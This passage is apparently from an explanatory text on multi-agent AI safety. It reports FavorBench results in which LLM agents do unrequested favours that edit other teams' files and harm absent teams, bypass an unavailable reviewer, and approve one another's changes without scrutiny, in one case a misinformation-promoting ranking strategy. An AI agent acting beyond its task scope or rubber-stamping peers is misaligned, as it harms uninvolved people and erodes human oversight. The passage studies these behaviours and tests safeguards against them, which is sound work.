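Choudhury and colleagues tested several ways to reduce favours or make them safer, using GPT-6 Luna and 20 runs for each condition. The first table covers the mixture of trap and harmless tasks:

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Trap favours that did harm | Tasks that Alice completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Agents may send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
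| Agents may edit files only for their own task | 0% | None | 0% |
| No shared channel | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |

Telling Alice where to send her requests stopped her from asking Bob, but he continued to volunteer. Telling Bob to edit files only for his own task stopped the favours completely. Under this rule, he may change a set of files W only if

W ⊆ T

where T is the set of files that his task requires. The same rule left Alice unable to complete any of her tasks, because the reviewer was unavailable.

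Such a rule provably prevents all harm if both the changes the reviewer approves and the changes an agent makes for its own task are harmless. The second condition is doubtful, because in the news example the agent that wrote the ranking code did harm while doing its own job. A narrow scope limits which agents can cause a problem, but the task itself still has to be safe.

Ordinary permissions were not enough in FavorBench. They reliably stopped Alice from editing Bob's files but let Bob edit them for any reason. To enforce the narrower rule, a designer would have to tie permissions to the current task as well as to ownership. The experiment tested only an instruction to the agents, which GPT-6 Luna followed every time. Other models might not follow it, and an enforced permission would not depend on whether they did.

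The second table covers runs made up entirely of trap tasks. The penalty took points from the agents for harm to absent teams. Both types of feedback told the agents about damage after they had made a change. The column of harmful favours per 100 tasks combines the researchers' rates for favours and harm:

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Tasks that Alice completed |
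|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 70.5% |
| Feedback listing the edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 83.0% |
| Feedback identifying the harmful change | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 83.5% |

The penalty and the more precise feedback each cut the number of harmful favours roughly in half. The penalty also discouraged some harmless ones. In one case, Bob had previously given Alice's product catalogue its own setting for how long to keep logs, which affected nobody else. With the penalty, he approved the same idea but didn't carry it out. The feedback didn't discourage harmless favours, but it comes only after the first damage and requires tests that detect harm to the absent teams.

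A designer could also allow a favour outside Bob's task if a check first shows that it is safe. Choudhury and colleagues prove that, under the same two conditions, this would prevent harm if the check never passes a harmful change. They did not test this, and acknowledge that such a check may not exist in practice, because the system may not know everyone a change affects.

Keeping the reviewer available worked best. It ended the favours and raised the share of tasks Alice completed from 54% to 93%. When the proper route worked, the agents had less need to bypass it. This supports paying for a second or faster reviewer before restricting help, although no reviewer is always available.

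A reviewer helps only if it examines the work. In Shen and colleagues' software team, coding agents tended to run existing tests and approve one another's changes without looking for conflicts. One agent that had written a balanced ranking method still approved another agent's strategy of promoting misinformation. Shen and colleagues say that simple forms of review did not close the gap between groups and single agents, though they give no figures. Running the ranking program on a sample of articles and counting the false ones would have been a better check. Payments that reward truthful reports would not have helped much, since they address deliberate lies and no agent seems to have gained from the incorrect documentation.

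The most dependable protection for an agent that needs help is a fallback plan that works without that help. Robot A has one as long as it leaves by 11:20. Some agents in FavorBench also found a fallback. In one task, Alice needed a newer version of a number-formatting package to print amounts in the German style, with dots between the thousands. Bob and the reviewer didn't answer, so she kept the old version and replaced its commas with dots in her own code. Her program then passed its tests.

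Such workarounds succeeded in only 12 of 4,000 tasks. Choudhury and colleagues had designed the tasks to require Bob's file, so the figure is weak evidence of how often fallbacks exist elsewhere. But it shows that an agent can't always find a fallback after a request fails. As with strong plans, one may not exist. A planner should therefore look for a fallback before it asks for help, and work out how long it can wait.

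### What it costs to distrust other agents

Every safeguard takes time or rejects some harmless help. Suppose robot A can check the aisle with a camera in 2 minutes. If it doesn't check and B's report is false, A wastes 10 minutes driving to the crate and back. Checking therefore saves time on average only if more than one in five of B's reports are false.

A tight deadline can make B's report worth checking even if B is usually right. If a wrong report arrives at 11:05, A can drive to the crate, return, take the detour and still reach the dock by 11:55. If it arrives at 11:15, the same trip makes A late, but checking first would let A take the detour and arrive at 11:57.

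Favours also bring substantial benefits in FavorBench. In the runs with only trap tasks and no remedy, for every 100 tasks, Alice completed 77.5 and 34 favours harmed an absent team. With a total ban on favours, both figures would have been zero. If the harm to the organisation from each harmful favour is less than 2.3 times the benefit of a completed task, the organisation is better off allowing all favours than banning them. With the more precise feedback, the break-even point rises to 4.6 times. Every task in these tests was a trap, so the figures overstate the danger of favours in work where traps are rare.

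This argument for trust is sound when the organisation gets the benefits, bears the losses, and can estimate both. It is weaker when the losses fall on outsiders, or when a single error could do severe damage. The shared resources in FavorBench include page limits and permission to read secret data. An organisation would have good reason to allow favours involving page limits but forbid those involving access to secret data.

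Designers don't yet have good ways to estimate these losses before they deploy a group of agents. Tests of individual agents can miss failures that arise from their interactions, and methods for testing whole groups are much less developed. Agents from different companies are particularly hard to test together, because the companies may not want to reveal how their systems work. Often no single company controls all the agents, tools and permissions involved, so nobody can run the complete test or fix everything it finds.
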